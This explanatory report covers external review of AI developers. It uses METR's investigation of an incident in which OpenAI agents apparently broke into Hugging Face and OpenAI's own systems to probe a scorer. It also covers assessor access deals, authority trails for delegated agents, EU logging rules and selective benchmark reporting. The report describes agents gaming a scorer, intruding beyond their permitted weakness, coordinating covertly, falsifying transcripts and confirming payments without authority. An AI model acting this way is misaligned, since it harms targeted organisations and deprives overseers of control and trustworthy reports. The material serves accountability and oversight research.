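METR took no fee. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but this is a minor concern because the investigators spent it on the analysis itself. METR's interest in future access is a bigger concern. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, which is similar to the Gujarat auditors' wish to be hired again. Readers cannot correct for its effect because the footnote gives no examples.

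### Disagreement over the investigation

METR and OpenAI both regard the exercise as a success. Wijk and colleagues say it sets a strong precedent, and an OpenAI spokesperson called it an important precedent for the industry. The investigation corrected OpenAI's account on at least one point. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers to the test. The investigators concluded from the transcripts that the agents, many of which were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive.

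Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was less satisfied, although Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators. He told the New York Times that the investigators had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing it.

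In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused the investigators anything. He pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts left on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected to the whole basis of the investigation because, as far as they knew, nobody had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent.

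The report is good evidence about one week of the agents' behaviour, which is more than the public usually gets. But the critics are right that it cannot show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the terms of the review excluded the repairs.

### An investigator with subpoena power

Arnold and Llerena propose that Congress create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, interview employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. The new body could similarly compel documents and testimony, and bring in organisations such as METR. After the Hugging Face attack, it could have set its own dates and demanded the records from after 13 July. If OpenAI had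 been required to preserve evidence, the body might also have been able to run the model that the company locked away.

Companies can object to giving investigators access on grounds of secrecy, as they do with audits. They worry that evaluators working on their premises could take what they learn to a rival. Arnold and Llerena would legally protect certain confidential information. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, notes that nuclear and aviation companies give outsiders access to their systems even though they also have intellectual property to protect. Secrecy therefore seems a better reason to control what an investigator publishes than to refuse access.

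Companies may also fear investigations without limits. Arnold and Llerena answer that an investigation should open only after a clearly defined trigger and should stay within the incident. This is sensible, but it could bring back the problem they want to solve, because OpenAI also used the incident to justify its dates. The investigator would need the power to decide where the incident began and ended.

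Another concern is overlap with other authorities. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies, according to Tom's Guide, and California sued OpenAI in November. The proposal would limit these investigations to one agency and give it priority.

Arnold and Llerena's safeguards leave two problems unsolved. Wijk and colleagues relied on researchers who talked to them freely, but employees might be more guarded with a government investigator, especially while their company is being sued. Congress could bar the findings from being used in court, but that would make it harder for people who were harmed to win compensation. The investigator also has to learn that an incident has happened. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, points out that companies still report such incidents voluntarily, so the proposal would also need to require companies to report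 them. Even then, the new body would investigate only after an incident, so it could not replace routine reviews.

### What OpenAI has agreed since

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published principles for its assessors. These include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, provided the delay has an end date.

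In October, the public learned of another review, with more restrictive terms than the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

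OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's 16 November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ by assessor.

Apollo's publication terms improve on the August terms in one respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions, as thezvi reports. The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI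 before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment. It may ask for more access during the review, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee that oversees safety, which will also receive the full findings. However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so under this rule the public could have learned very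 little from the August report.

METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Altman's promise remains unfulfilled. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry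 it won't be enough*, 2026).

Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that wider access is practical. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block publication and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe these removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. But evaluators in the lowest tier of Anthropic's scheme, such as SecureBio, still need its permission to publish.

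### Terms to settle in writing

Charnock and colleagues recommend that reviewers receive any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They also recommend that the right to redact be narrow and that reports state whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. A reviewer can ask for the following terms in any review, including one of a hiring tool.

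| Term | What to write down | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of access | The exact versions, internals, documents and live systems that the reviewer may use | The review is about the company's internal practices, but the reviewer can only send queries. |
| Scope | The systems, dates and questions, the reason for each limit, and who can widen them | The company chose the dates, and known events fall just outside them. |
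| Time | Working days, team size, and time to follow up after the first draft | Important records arrive on the last day. |
| Place of work | Where the reviewer may read records, and access to them until the report is final | The reviewer cannot reopen a record to check a sentence. |
| Staff | The reviewer's right to choose whom to interview, without a manager present | Employees need approval before they can talk. |
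| Right to ask for more | A deadline for answers, written reasons for refusals, and someone outside the project who settles disputes | The company selected the records, and nobody can explain how. |
| Publication | A short list of what the company may remove, a deadline for its comments, and the right to mark every removal | The company may remove anything non-public, or the reviewer may not reveal that it did. |
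| Payment and future access | All fees, free services and promises of later work | The reviewer needs the same company's goodwill to do the next review. |

If a company refuses some of these terms, the review may still be worth doing, but the reviewer should state each refusal in the report, next to the findings it affects.

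## Finding out who authorised an AI system's actions

A reviewer who can see all of a company's records may still be unable to tell who authorised an AI system's actions. Most systems keep an activity log, which lists actions and times. An authority trail shows who permitted an action, within what limits, and who could have refused.

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, distinguishes between what a system can do and what it has the right to do. An agent with the password to a payment system can pay anyone, but it has authority to pay only if someone who holds that right has granted it. The log can look the same whether an agent does a task perfectly without permission or causes harm within its permission because somebody set the limits badly.

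In the hiring example, a score is advice that a recruiter can ignore. Once the tool rejects applicants automatically, it exercises the employer's authority, and someone at the employer must have decided to let it. The log would list the rejections but not that decision.

### What a usable trail contains

| Field | What to record | What a reviewer cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person or body | Who gave the permission, in what role, and who could have refused | Whether that person was entitled to give it |
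| Permission | The kind of action, in words specific enough to test | Whether the system did something of that kind |
| Limits | Amounts, recipients, purposes, and any check that a person must make | Whether the system went too far |
| Time | When the permission starts and ends, and when each action took place | Whether the permission existed when the system acted |
| Onward delegation | Whether the holder may pass the permission on, to whom it did so, and with what limits | Whether the system that acted had any link to the person who gave permission |
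| Changes | The old and new wording of permissions and standing instructions, with the names of the editor and the approver | Which rules applied on the day |
| Withdrawal | Who ended the permission, when, and when the software stopped accepting it | Whether the system acted on a cancelled permission |

The record of a withdrawn permission needs two times, when somebody cancelled it and when the software stopped accepting it, because software that checks permissions only at the start of a session can go on accepting a cancelled one. Bucci and Lu point out that even if the software checks every action, a cancellation and an action can happen at the same moment, so the company needs a rule for that case.

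The company that runs an agent has to create the trail, since it grants the permissions. But the agent's day-to-day operators should not hold the only copy. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that an operator with access to the host machine can rewrite ordinary logs. Internal audit, or another department outside the operators' reporting line, could hold a second copy, preferably in a form that reveals later edits. If a vendor runs the agent, the contract should give the buyer a right to the records.

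The reviewer should also check the trail against other sources. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest comparing the company's list of agents, delegations and credentials with the systems that issue identities, store passwords and control connections.

### A purchasing agent pays a false invoice

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A fraudster obtains a supplier's invoice for €18,400 and sends the manufacturer a copy with a different bank account. The agent pays it, and the manufacturer discovers the fraud when the supplier asks for its money.

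The reviewer starts with the log, which shows that on 9 March the agent matched the invoice to an order and a delivery at 10:14, received confirmation of the supplier's new bank details at 10:15, and paid at 10:16. The log establishes the sequence of events, the amount and the destination, but not whether anyone broke a rule. If the agent had no permission to pay new accounts, the payment software should have blocked it. If it had permission, the company needs a stricter rule. If somebody had cancelled the permission a week earlier, the cancellation never reached the software.

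Next, the reviewer reads the approvals. On 10 January the finance director had authorised the agent to pay invoices of up to €20,000 that matched an order and a delivery. The permission ran until 30 June. If a supplier's bank details changed, an accounts clerk first had to telephone the supplier to confirm them. The payment met the conditions on amount, date and matching, so the reviewer only has to check the telephone call. The file contains a confirmation from the accounts department but no note of a call. At this point the reviewer would probably conclude that the clerk had been careless.

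The chain of delegation shows that the clerk was not responsible. On 2 February the accounts manager had told a second AI agent to keep supplier records up to date. She was thinking of addresses and contact names, but her instruction did not exclude bank details. The second agent copied the new account number from the false invoice and sent the confirmation, and the clerk never saw the request. The finance director's permission required a person to make the call and did not allow the manager to delegate that check to software.

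The reviewer can now see that the manager's instruction was too loose, that the second agent confirmed something it had no authority to confirm, and that the payment software accepted the confirmation without checking its source. Bucci and Lu recommend that software refuse any action whose authorisation it cannot verify, a check that would have prevented this loss.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, describes the manager's mistake in general terms. Someone who gives an agent a goal also gives it discretion over how to reach that goal. Passi and Singh warn that people can remain formally accountable for an outcome when they no longer know how the decisions behind it were made. The clerk would have taken the blame for a check he no longer controlled.

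### How trails break

Shared credentials often make it hard to tell who authorised an action. If the manager had lent the second agent her password, the log would show her confirming the bank details, and the reviewer would have no reason to look for another agent. Bucci and Lu expect people to share credentials when the software doesn't let them delegate only some of their permissions. A reviewer who finds a shared login should therefore ask whether staff had a way to grant more limited access.

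Approvals given in conversation can be disputed later. The finance director might have told the manager over lunch that the second agent could handle bank details too. Even if the permission was real, the two may remember it differently after a loss, and the director has a reason to deny it. The manager could have prevented the dispute by writing the approval down and asking the director to confirm it before the agent acted. A note she writes after the loss is much weaker evidence.

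Instructions that agents pass to one another are harder to trace. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that, while it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the agents' main message board. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agent runs, the investigators found 9 that had received assignments traceable to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

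None of the agents had the authority to give these assignments. OpenAI had told them to attack their test targets only through one specified weakness, and they were not supposed to communicate at all. A perfect record of which agent instructed which would show how the attack spread, but would not make it authorised. A reviewer has to trace the instructions back to a person or organisation with the right to permit the action, and if the trail ends at an agent, nobody authorised it.

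AI reviewers can misjudge whether an action was authorised. One agent in the incident had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. An AI agent helping the investigators suggested that an earlier analysis may have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Those agents had no authority to approve it, so the reviewer should have given their approval no weight.

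The investigators also lacked exact times for the agent's actions. Their transcripts showed only roughly when each run began and ended, so they had to reconstruct the time of each action and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Without reliable times, a reviewer cannot show that a permission came before the action it supposedly covered.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

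A chatbot's system prompt is the instructions it receives with every conversation. A single edit to the prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour for all users without changing the underlying model. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI twice blamed unapproved edits for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had edited Grok's prompt without approval. Babuschkin did not name the employee but said they had previously worked at OpenAI. According to VentureBeat, he wished the employee had talked to him or asked for confirmation first, and a former xAI engineer asked whether people could really change the prompt without review. That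 question matters because even if Babuschkin had approved the edit verbally, his approval might have left no more of a record than the unapproved edit did.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company also said the change had bypassed its review process and promised new checks on employees' edits.

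News reports differ on who made the May change. Newsday (2025) attributed it to an xAI employee, while Cheddar noted that the company had not identified anyone. Cheddar's version is closer to xAI's quoted words, which give neither a name nor a role. xAI's promise to restrict employees suggests, but does not confirm, that an insider was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI also did not disclose what happened to the people involved.

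xAI may well know who made the edit, and it may have good reasons not to publish the name. The public would learn more from the person's role, how the edit got past the review, and who was responsible for stopping it. The company restored the earlier prompt, and Grok's prompts later appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder (2025). This lets outsiders read the instructions. It does not tell them who approved the text or prove that the live chatbot uses it.

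### What EU law requires

The record-keeping articles of the EU's AI Act cover events but mostly leave out who authorised them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. The article requires the log to identify people only for remote biometric identification, where it must show who verified the results. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

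Other articles deal with responsibility in general. Article 17 requires the provider to have procedures for managing modifications and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The provider must keep these documents for ten years. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the hiring tool, such documents could show a reviewer who was in charge of modifications, but not necessarily who approved a particular one. Logs may also be deleted sooner than these documents, so if a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the accountability framework will still exist but the log of her rejection may be gone.

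The Act comes closest to requiring a record of who authorised an AI system's actions when police use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect or convicted person. They must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also document each use in the police file.

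The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but it lets the European Commission limit the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 for AI in regulated products if product law already gives at least equivalent protection. When the delayed high-risk duties take effect, a system lawfully on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. The duties would probably never apply to the purchasing agent, because paying suppliers is not one of the Act's high-risk fields.

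### Surveillance, cost and secrecy

An authority trail attaches names to decisions, so a company could use it to monitor its staff. How much it could monitor them depends on what it records. The fields above cover people who grant, change or withdraw permissions. At the manufacturer, these are mainly the finance director and the accounts manager, so the trail leaves out most of what other employees do. The reviewer can also use roles instead of names until a finding depends on one person's conduct. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which would be a good time to explain what the trail records. A trail can also protect junior staff, as it did the clerk, but only if it records managers' decisions as carefully as everyone else's.

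Bucci and Lu accept that checking authority at every action can slow a system down and that detailed records of delegation need investment. But much of the record-keeping is avoidable. If the purchasing agent pays 3,000 invoices a month under one permission, the trail needs one entry for that permission, and each payment in the log needs only the permission's reference number. Tracking agents that delegate to one another at high speed costs more because it requires automatic recording. A company that cannot afford this can forbid its agents to delegate. An agent that only drafts emails needs hardly any trail, since a person decides whether to send them.

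The secrecy objection has some merit because a full trail shows which accounts can move money or rewrite a model's instructions, which would help a thief. Companies should leave passwords out of the trail and keep the full version out of public reports. A reviewer can still read the full version on site, as with other confidential material. Under the AI Act, authorities that obtain a provider's logs must treat them as confidential.

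## Checking whether results have been left out

An authority trail covers what an AI system did and who allowed it. Reviewers also need a record of every test, because a company can mislead them with results that are all true. The vendor of the hiring tool could do so in four ways:

- **Reporting the best of many runs.** It tests ten versions of the tool and presents the highest score.
- **Choosing the test.** It measures differences by sex, where the tool does well, and not by age.
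- **Choosing the sample.** It tests the tool on applications for graduate jobs, which few people over fifty send in.
- **Not publishing.** It leaves the fifth fairness test out of its report or, like an employer that posts no bias audit, publishes nothing at all.

### The best of many runs

Every test score depends partly on luck, since different questions or judges would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If a company tests several equally good versions and reports only the top score, that score will usually be inflated by luck.

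Suppose the luck follows a bell curve and is independent from one version to the next. The expected gain from picking the best of n versions, in standard errors, is then

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single version's luck falls below x. The formula averages over every possible top score, weighting each by the chance that one version reaches it and the other n − 1 fall short.

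| Versions tested | Expected gain from luck alone, in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes early. Going from 10 versions to 27 adds only half a standard error.

If the vendor measures the gap between age groups with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the best-looking of ten equally unfair versions will appear about 3 points fairer than it is. That would hardly disguise the 18-point gap in the running example, but it could completely hide a 3-point gap. The gain is smaller if all the versions are tested on the same applications, because they then share some of their random error. Testing the winner again on fresh applications removes the gain, because the new random error is independent of the old.

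### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard for AI models. Users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the leaderboard of letting a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result.

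They combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private tests, they also collected about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025 and worked out which company each anonymous model belonged to. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10, the start-up Reka one, and academic laboratories none. Meta's public entry for Llama 4 was also a customised model, according to a statement from the leaderboard quoted by Willison (2025). Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

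The paper gives two inconsistent estimates, both from simulations, of how much the private tests helped. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in the summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. The operators objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation simply drew scores from a bell curve, so its result depended on how wide the researchers had made the curve. The main text now describes a simulation based on sample contests, so the 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier version of the paper.

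The researchers' test on the live leaderboard is better evidence. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. Two identical copies would then differ by 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is not unusual. But with chance differences this large, a company could gain several places by entering the same model twice and keeping the better score.

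In Arena's own simulation, the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. This fits the table above if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible with that many votes. The two sides therefore disagree less about the effect of luck than their headline figures suggest. Arena added that the gain fades as new votes come in, and that a leaderboard is meant to find the version people actually prefer.

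They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues inferred from the uneven numbers that only some companies knew they could test several versions. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test several versions if Arena had capacity, and that Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. The uneven numbers alone are not enough to settle this, because large companies also build more models.

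Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its 2025 reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April, any model that was tested anonymously and then released keeps a "preliminary" score until enough fresh votes arrive. The policy also provides for a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score.

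The fresh votes remove most of the effect of luck, but readers still cannot see how many versions a company tried. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. A reader cannot tell from the overall number of tests whether a particular winner was one of two versions or one of forty.

### Choosing a favourable test

Even a score that isn't due to luck can mislead if the company has prepared for that particular test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. Without any, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live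 voting. That is a fair objection to applying the result to the leaderboard, but the experiment still shows why a reviewer should ask for results on tests that the company did not train for.

Companies also choose which parts of a product to test. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards describe the model but omit the software around it, including login controls, isolation from other systems and logging. A reader of such a card might learn that the model refuses to help with hacking but not whether a stranger could get into the product.

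### The two sets of transcripts from OpenAI

OpenAI used different searches to find the two sets of transcripts it gave the Hugging Face investigators. It assembled the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. It found the second set of 1,196 by searching for agents that had used the main message board during the incident.

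The first search looked for traces of an attack, which is a reasonable way to learn how intruders got in. But records selected for signs of an attack are a poor guide to how common the attack was, and they can leave out agents that did the preparatory work. This can explain why the first set of records missed most of the relevant activity, even if nobody hid anything.

With the second set, Wijk and colleagues could connect most messages to the agents that had written and read them, sort the messages by project and work out the order of events. They could also calculate rates, and found that of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually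 the main coordinator.

The larger set was probably not the only reason the investigators found the falsified transcripts on that visit. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this behaviour, and they added a more specific one. A reviewer who finds nothing should consider both missing records and a weak search, since either can leave the same gap in a report.

### What developers leave out of safety reports

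Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. Outsiders can, however, count the subjects a report skips.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

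Part of that difference comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so those studies were bound to cover it, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every subject it skipped. The trend over time is better evidence of omission. Developers' average score on environmental cost fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, so companies had stopped reporting something they knew how to report. The score on bias fell less steadily, dropping to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rising to 1.09 in the next.

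Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One company employee said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said that companies avoid looking bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". A third attributed the gaps in reporting to a lack of good tests for most of these subjects. This explanation is more innocent, and it is probably true for privacy and for the working conditions of people who label data.

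These are the most direct statements from staff about unwelcome results, but the speakers are anonymous and name no company, so no company has had to answer them. They describe subjects that companies avoid, and none describes a finished study that a company suppressed. The count excluded joint evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so it cannot show how much companies omit there.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting evaluations, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. The score measures only how well they documented the tests.

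### When the audit itself misses the problem

Auditors can leave results out without knowing it if their software never runs a check they think it ran. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe how this happened to them in *Auditing the Audit*. They used two small open models to audit five safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They altered the questions to see whether the scores responded as they should. For example, changing the layout should not affect the scores, whereas reversing the meaning of a question often should.

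They found five kinds of failure, none of which a reader could have seen in the final numbers.

| Failure | What happened | What a reader might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The change never reached the model | On two benchmarks, one type of altered question was identical to the original, because the team had updated one file and not another. | The model is not affected by layout. |
| The software could not read the answers | It understood only 44% of one model's answers on a truthfulness benchmark and marked the rest wrong. | The model is usually wrong. |
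| The scoring broke the benchmark's rules | It counted the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct choice, and one model scored 99%. | The model is almost perfectly fair. |
| The margin of error ignored pairing | It treated each question and its altered version as unrelated, although they belong together. | The result is more or less certain than it really is. |
| The same number had two meanings | A model's score did not move when the team swapped the social group in a question, but it was right only 34% of the time with three options. | The model is fair, or the benchmark is broken. |

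The evidence for the fourth failure is the weakest, because Li and colleagues illustrate it with a model from outside the main study and have no direct before-and-after comparison.

One of the scoring errors appeared while the team was repairing the first failure. For most questions, the new scorer could not find the values for either possible answer, so it used the same default. Changing the wording then seemed to have exactly zero effect. The team noticed the error only when they looked at the raw values behind the scores.

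The study then applied six checks to each of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and treated none of the results as confirmed. No result could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals, so this outcome is little evidence about the benchmarks themselves. The study also cannot show how often such failures occur elsewhere, since it covered only two models and 200 questions per benchmark. It does show that an audit can report no problem because its software never checked for one. A reviewer can test for this by planting a known fault, such as an age penalty in a test version of the hiring tool, and seeing whether the audit reports it.

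### Four checks, in order

**A register of all runs** comes first because the other checks depend on it. The vendor should open it before the first test and record each run's date, tool version, data, person responsible and result. It should also include abandoned and exploratory runs, labelled as such. Otherwise, staff could leave out an unwelcome run by calling it a trial. The reviewer can compare the register with computing bills and the testing software's logs.

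Repairs need entries as well. Li and colleagues recommend recording, for each fault:

- what kind of fault it was
- when and how someone found it
- which results it affected
- what the wrong figure looked like
- whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
- how the team fixed it
- how far the result moved
- what remains unfixed

They argue that nobody can audit the entry unless it includes the wrong figure and the size of the change. Readers cannot distinguish a team that publishes only its cleaned-up results from one that never found its errors.

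**Fixing measures in advance** prevents a company from choosing the test after seeing the scores. Before testing the hiring tool, the reviewer and the vendor should write down which groups they will compare, how large a gap counts as a failure, how many applications they will use and when testing will stop. The reviewer should have the final say. They can run further tests if the report labels them as additions.

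Li and colleagues give an example of how such a plan can restrain the researchers who wrote it. They had registered a measure of whether the benchmarks test what they are meant to test, and planned to have people check it. When they dropped the human check, they followed the fallback their plan required by giving the measure a more modest name and withdrawing the claims that depended on the check.

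A **denominator** is the total behind a count. If the vendor reports four good results, the reviewer should ask how many tests it ran. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of failure, 120 combinations in all. The auditors recorded whether each failure was present even when they could not measure its effect. If they had counted only the failures with measurable effects, the total would have left out those that are hardest to study.

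A company that omits records may also omit them from its own list, so the reviewer needs a second source. Wijk and colleagues used the message board, which existed separately from the transcripts. They repeated their test of 100 random messages on the larger set and found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the remaining one.

Such a test can be small. If a tenth of the records are missing, a random sample of 30 has only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of including none of them. For the hiring tool, the reviewer could pick 30 rejected applicants at random from the employer's correspondence and look for each one in the vendor's data.

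**A declared-scope statement** says what a record covers and excludes. Ghanem and Al-Bander want one for every record that supports an important conclusion, with three fields: whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. Applied to OpenAI's transcripts, it would look like this:

| Field | First set, about 285 transcripts | Second set, 1,196 transcripts |
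|---|---|---|
| Did the observation finish? | Nobody had checked this when the investigators began. | Mostly, but the majority of transcripts lack a small part. |
| Population | Agent runs that showed signs of the intrusion | Runs by two models between 7 and 13 July that mention the main message board |
| Left out, and why | Runs that the intrusion search did not select, which held most of the relevant activity | Agents that communicated only elsewhere, because the search looked for one board, and later events, because they were out of scope |

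Such a statement is necessary even when nobody could have tampered with a record. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that took digital fingerprints of web pages to detect later changes. It had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because it might have read only part of each page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. Each fingerprint was correct for the part the software had read, but a reader would have taken it as evidence about the whole page. Their rule is that a record without a declared scope supports no conclusion beyond what was directly observed.

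### Marking what has to stay confidential

Some omissions are justified, but a result should not be left out just because it is unfavourable. A report may have to leave out an unrepaired security hole, applicants' personal data, or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. Test designers keep questions secret so that companies cannot train models on the answers. Singh and colleagues accept that a company may need to test an unreleased model anonymously.

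A reviewer can usually disclose that results were left out without revealing them. For the hiring tool, the reviewer might write: "The vendor ran eleven tests. We report nine. We read the other two, which describe a security weakness, and they do not change our conclusion." This tells the reader how many tests were run, why two were left out, and whether they affect the conclusion. If the reviewer was not allowed to read those two, the reviewer must remove the last sentence and limit the conclusion to the other nine.

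Wijk and colleagues marked gaps in several ways. They put paraphrases of the agents' reasoning in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. Where OpenAI had removed details of a model's training, a note in square brackets says what the details were about and gives intellectual property as the reason for removing them. They neither quoted nor paraphrased one passage because they were unsure what it meant and did not want to suggest false precision.

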